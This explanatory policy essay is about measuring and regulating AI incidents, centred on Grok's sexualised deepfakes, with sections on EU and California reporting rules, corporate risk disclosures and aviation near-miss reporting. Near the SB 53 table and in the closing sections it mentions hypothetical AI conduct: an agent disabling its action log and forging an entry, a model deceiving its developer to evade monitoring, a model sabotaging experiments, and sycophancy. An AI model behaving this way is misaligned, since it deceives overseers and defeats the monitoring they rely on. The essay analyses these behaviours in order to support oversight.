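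Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's January measures but kept its investigation open. Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualised images when told that the people in them hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Grok complied with 45 of their 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 about two weeks later, a drop small enough to be chance. By then Grok's account had largely stopped posting such images publicly, but the chatbot still complied with most of the reporters' private requests.

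In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on xAI's platform. Hosting an old picture is different from making a new one, so the report doesn't by itself show that Grok was still behaving as it had before.

Ofcom and the Commission have both been slow to decide. Ofcom tested Grok after X had changed it, so the tests are poor evidence of how Grok behaved in December. In October, Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. Vergnolle still treated the Commission's investigation as open on 3 December.

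### One incident or millions

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, counts a harmful event or a continuous episode as one incident. Later lawsuits and investigations belong to the same incident. The whole Grok episode therefore counts once. So does a 2018 accident at an Amazon warehouse, in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital.

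Counting episodes makes sense for engineers who want to know what went wrong. A few missing safeguards explain most of the Grok images, so three million separate entries would repeat the same lesson. But someone who adds up incidents to see whether AI is becoming more harmful will count the Grok episode and the can of bear repellent as one incident each.

Counting images shows how many were made but not how many people were harmed. Two hundred pictures might show 200 women, or one woman whose former boyfriend kept asking the model for more. Neither estimate counted the people depicted or could show how many of them lost sleep, work or friends because of the images.

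Even a perfect count of images wouldn't show how readily Grok complied. If it made 3 million sexualised images, its compliance rate would be 30% if users had asked for 10 million, but 97% if they had asked for 3.1 million. The Center's figure of 65% doesn't show this either, because it is a share of the images Grok posted, including answers to harmless requests, and leaves out every refusal. The Reuters test was much smaller, but it did count refusals.

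### Penalties for a picture and duties for a service

Some laws apply to each picture, so a prosecutor can bring a case over a single one if there is an identifiable person in it and someone to charge. In Britain, it is a crime to share an intimate picture of someone without their consent, even if the picture is fake. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such a picture.

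X preferred this approach. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X said in January that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. Users who asked for these pictures deserve blame, but prosecutors could never handle millions of cases one by one, and convicting a thousand users would leave Grok just as likely to help the next one.

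British and EU rules on online platforms put duties on the service instead. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* sets out some of the British duties, including managing the risks a company has identified and acting on complaints. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, nine months before the Grok episode. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One described the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

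A regulator can find a breach of such a duty without ruling on any particular picture. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says that Meta did not properly assess how severe and how probable scam advertisements were on Facebook and Instagram, and did too little about them. The Commission cited millions of advertisements and billions of views, but its case is about Meta's assessment and safeguards. If it confirms these findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

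The drawback is that this approach depends on which services the duty covers. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to assess it, and that platforms shouldn't be able to leave out integrated services at will. In Britain, X has duties because people shared the pictures there, but Ofcom decided it couldn't pursue xAI in the same case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it has certain features, such as letting users interact with each other or searching the web. The duty could therefore cover a model in one app but not in another, even if the model behaves identically in both.

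The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies one test to people who use an AI system and another to companies that supply it. Users break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so an accidental image doesn't count. A supplier breaks it if it intends the system to make such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and reasonable safeguards are missing. The second condition tests the system's disposition, since a single picture isn't enough unless someone can get such a picture again.

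The regulation's explanatory text doesn't say how many tries an investigator may use. GEMA needed up to 176 tries to get a famous tune out of Suno, and regulators will have to decide whether an image that takes that many is "reproducible". The ban on images of adults covers only realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity, so many of the swimwear pictures in the public count of 3 million would fall outside it. Prosecutors can still use ordinary criminal law against individual images.

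### What triggers a report

Other rules require companies to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong, and each defines a reportable incident differently. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, defines an incident most broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separates incidents, in which an AI system leads to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

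The EU's AI Act requires companies to report any "serious incident", which it defines as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes (quoted in full in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) notes that the Act doesn't define plain "incidents" or require companies to report them.

Two articles of the Act use this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models and requires reports to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

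The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can comply with Article 55. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code adds a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Two of the four kinds of incident listed in the law depend on "catastrophic risk", which roughly means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single event.

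| Rule | Reportable event | Can behaviour alone be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm | No |
| AI Incident Database | Near harm | Yes |
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | No |
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| AI Act | Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Sometimes, because the breach itself counts |
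| AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Yes, for instance if a model copies its own weights to an outside server |
| SB 53 | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to weights, resulting in death or injury | No |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No |
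| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Yes, outside a test designed to elicit this, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The last row is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Suppose an agent doing real work inside an AI company switches off the log of its actions and writes a false entry to hide this. The company has to report it under this clause if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if it happened in a test designed to elicit this behavior. A model can also change for the worse without meeting any of SB 53's four triggers, as GPT-4o did when an update made it flatter its users.

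The EU Code deals with tendencies mostly under risk assessment, not incident reporting. BCLP reports that the Code lists propensities such as lawlessness, discriminatory bias and misalignment with human intent among the sources of risk that developers should consider. A developer that found its model becoming more lawless in tests would therefore include this in its risk assessment, but would file an incident report only if the lawlessness led to a reportable event.

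The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 73 formally applies from that date too, but it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also apply. Under the amended *Article 113*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

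The Grok episode clearly meets the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident. It almost certainly meets none of the definitions in SB 53, because the harm was spread over many people and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Article 73 wasn't in force that winter, and an image generator on a social network isn't normally a high-risk system. Article 55 is the most likely to apply, since xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but xAI could dispute whether Grok's image model was covered and whether pictures that users requested were an "incident" involving the model. So although the episode was one of the most widely reported AI harms of the year, xAI may not have had to report it under any of these laws.

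Article 73 does have one rule that would help investigators in a similar case. A provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it tells the authorities. Victims want an immediate fix, and the provider can make one once it has notified them. If it also keeps a copy of the old version, testers can measure how often that version misbehaved. Ofcom would have learned more if it could have tested the December version of Grok.

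### What companies told their investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents with the risks companies had disclosed. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A warning in a filing about inaccurate chatbot answers describes a tendency, so the study compares warnings about tendencies with events that later happened.

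The researchers combined three public databases and grouped the records into 9,001 incidents, using the AI Incident Database's rule that a continuous episode counts as one incident. Language models gave each incident one of 24 risk types, and a person checked a sample of 100. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filings from before and after the incident. The Grok episode is among the rest because the study leaves out private companies such as X.

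Each incident also received exactly one "layer", the first at which harm arose:

- The capability layer is for harm from the system's own outputs or behaviour, such as an error or a biased answer.
- The human interaction layer includes cases where someone turns a working system against another person.
- The systemic layer is for harm to wider systems such as the labour market, and includes any harm that exists only in aggregate.

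An example of the third would be a flood of fake photographs that makes people doubt real ones, even though no single fake does much damage. A hiring model's bias, by contrast, harms particular applicants, though it may be visible only across many decisions. The codebook puts biased outputs in the capability layer.

Assigning each incident to only one layer prevents double counting, but it forces coders to choose in cases like Grok's. Under the codebook, pictures that users request to humiliate somebody belong to the human interaction layer. But making those pictures and posting them in public was also a fault in Grok's own behaviour. Whichever layer a coder picks, the totals will leave out the other part of the explanation. The codebook has a similar difficulty with responsibility. It treats a platform as the deployer when the platform's own AI answers in public, but treats an individual's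 revenge deepfake as personal use with no deployer.

For half of the 1,901 incidents, the companies' filings did not name the type of risk involved, either before or after the event. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, but 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

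Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm mainly when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company has violated can sue, but nobody in particular can sue over a polluted information environment. The gap in disclosure also appears within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it is not just a result of some companies disclosing more than others. But the researchers couldn't observe what the incidents cost, so they can't tell whether the undisclosed harms cost the companies nothing.

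The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the test for a match is lenient. In a sample of matches, nearly half rested on a general sentence, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". An investor would learn very little from such sentences about how often any particular model fails. Companies started disclosing many kinds of risk at about the same time after ChatGPT came out, and only 6% of new disclosures followed a similar incident at the same company within the previous year.

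### What an incident count leaves out

A count of incidents can't show which system is more dangerous without the number of uses. A chatbot involved in 5 incidents in 10 million conversations is 50 times as dangerous per conversation as one involved in 20 incidents in 2 billion. Public databases rarely include the number of conversations, because only the companies know it.

Counts also miss harms that nobody notices or reports. A woman may never learn that a colleague made a fake nude picture of her in a private chat. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases depend on the press and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are writing about it.

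Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing cases by comparing two lists. If one database has 400 incidents, another has 300 and 100 appear in both, then the second list has caught a quarter of the first. If it catches a quarter of all incidents, the total is

400 × 300 / 100 = 1,200

although the two lists together contain only 600. This assumes that getting onto one list doesn't make an incident more likely to get onto the other. Databases that rely on the same newspapers violate this assumption, so the true total would probably be higher still. An estimate like this also can't detect harms that have no chance of appearing on either list.

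The third gap is near misses, where something goes wrong but luck or a last safeguard prevents harm. Near misses usually far outnumber accidents and can have the same causes.

### Near misses in aviation

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew, who had received no such warning, made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

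American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. If a pilot has unintentionally broken a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

NASA warns that these reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them. They are good for finding causes, such as a confusing chart, and one report can be enough to get a chart corrected. To measure rates, many airlines analyse the data recorded on all their flights, which shows how often planes approach a runway too fast even if no pilot reports it.

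AI companies could use both methods. An employee might report that an agent tried to email a customer database to a stranger and that only a permission check stopped it. Software could then search the logs of similar tasks to see how often agents try this. It would also be a near miss if a chatbot made a picture undressing someone and a filter caught it at the last moment. If the chatbot refused to make the picture, that wouldn't count as a near miss, because its safeguard worked as intended.

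The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots know when they have nearly hit a mountain, and because their own lives are at risk, they have a strong reason to keep it from happening again. An AI company's staff may never see a near miss among billions of conversations, and searching the logs for one raises privacy problems that flight data mostly don't.

### Too many reports, or too few tests

Requiring companies to report tendencies and near misses as well as harm could overwhelm regulators. A model that has 100 million conversations a day and attempts something dangerous in one of every 100,000 would do so 1,000 times a day. No regulator could read the resulting 365,000 reports a year from one company, and a report about a new kind of attack would be easy to miss.

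This is a good argument against reporting every output separately, but a company can report a tendency once. It could state how often each version of its model shows the behaviour, in which situations, and how it tested for it, then report again if the rate rises sharply. In December, a single page stating that Grok complied with most requests to undress real people would have been more useful than three million links to pictures.

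The objection that reporting duties discourage testing is harder to answer. A company that finds a dangerous tendency has to report it and may later have the report used against it in court, and it can avoid both by not testing. SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting deception in tests designed to elicit it, but much of the best evidence about tendencies comes from such tests. Under this exemption, a developer could watch its model sabotage 11 of 20 simulated experiments and not have to report an incident.

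Regulators could promise, as in aviation, not to penalise a company for what it reports promptly. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report under the EU Code is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little. Regulators could also require every developer to run certain tests and report the results, so that no developer gains by not looking for problems. Developers would still have less reason to go beyond the required tests, so the promise of leniency would have to cover voluntary tests too.

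Tests for images of child abuse carry an additional risk, because making such an image can be a crime even for a tester. The EU's ban allows such red-teaming where national law gives testers a defence. Where no such defence exists, a developer may have to avoid making any image, for example by checking whether its model refuses the request before image generation begins.
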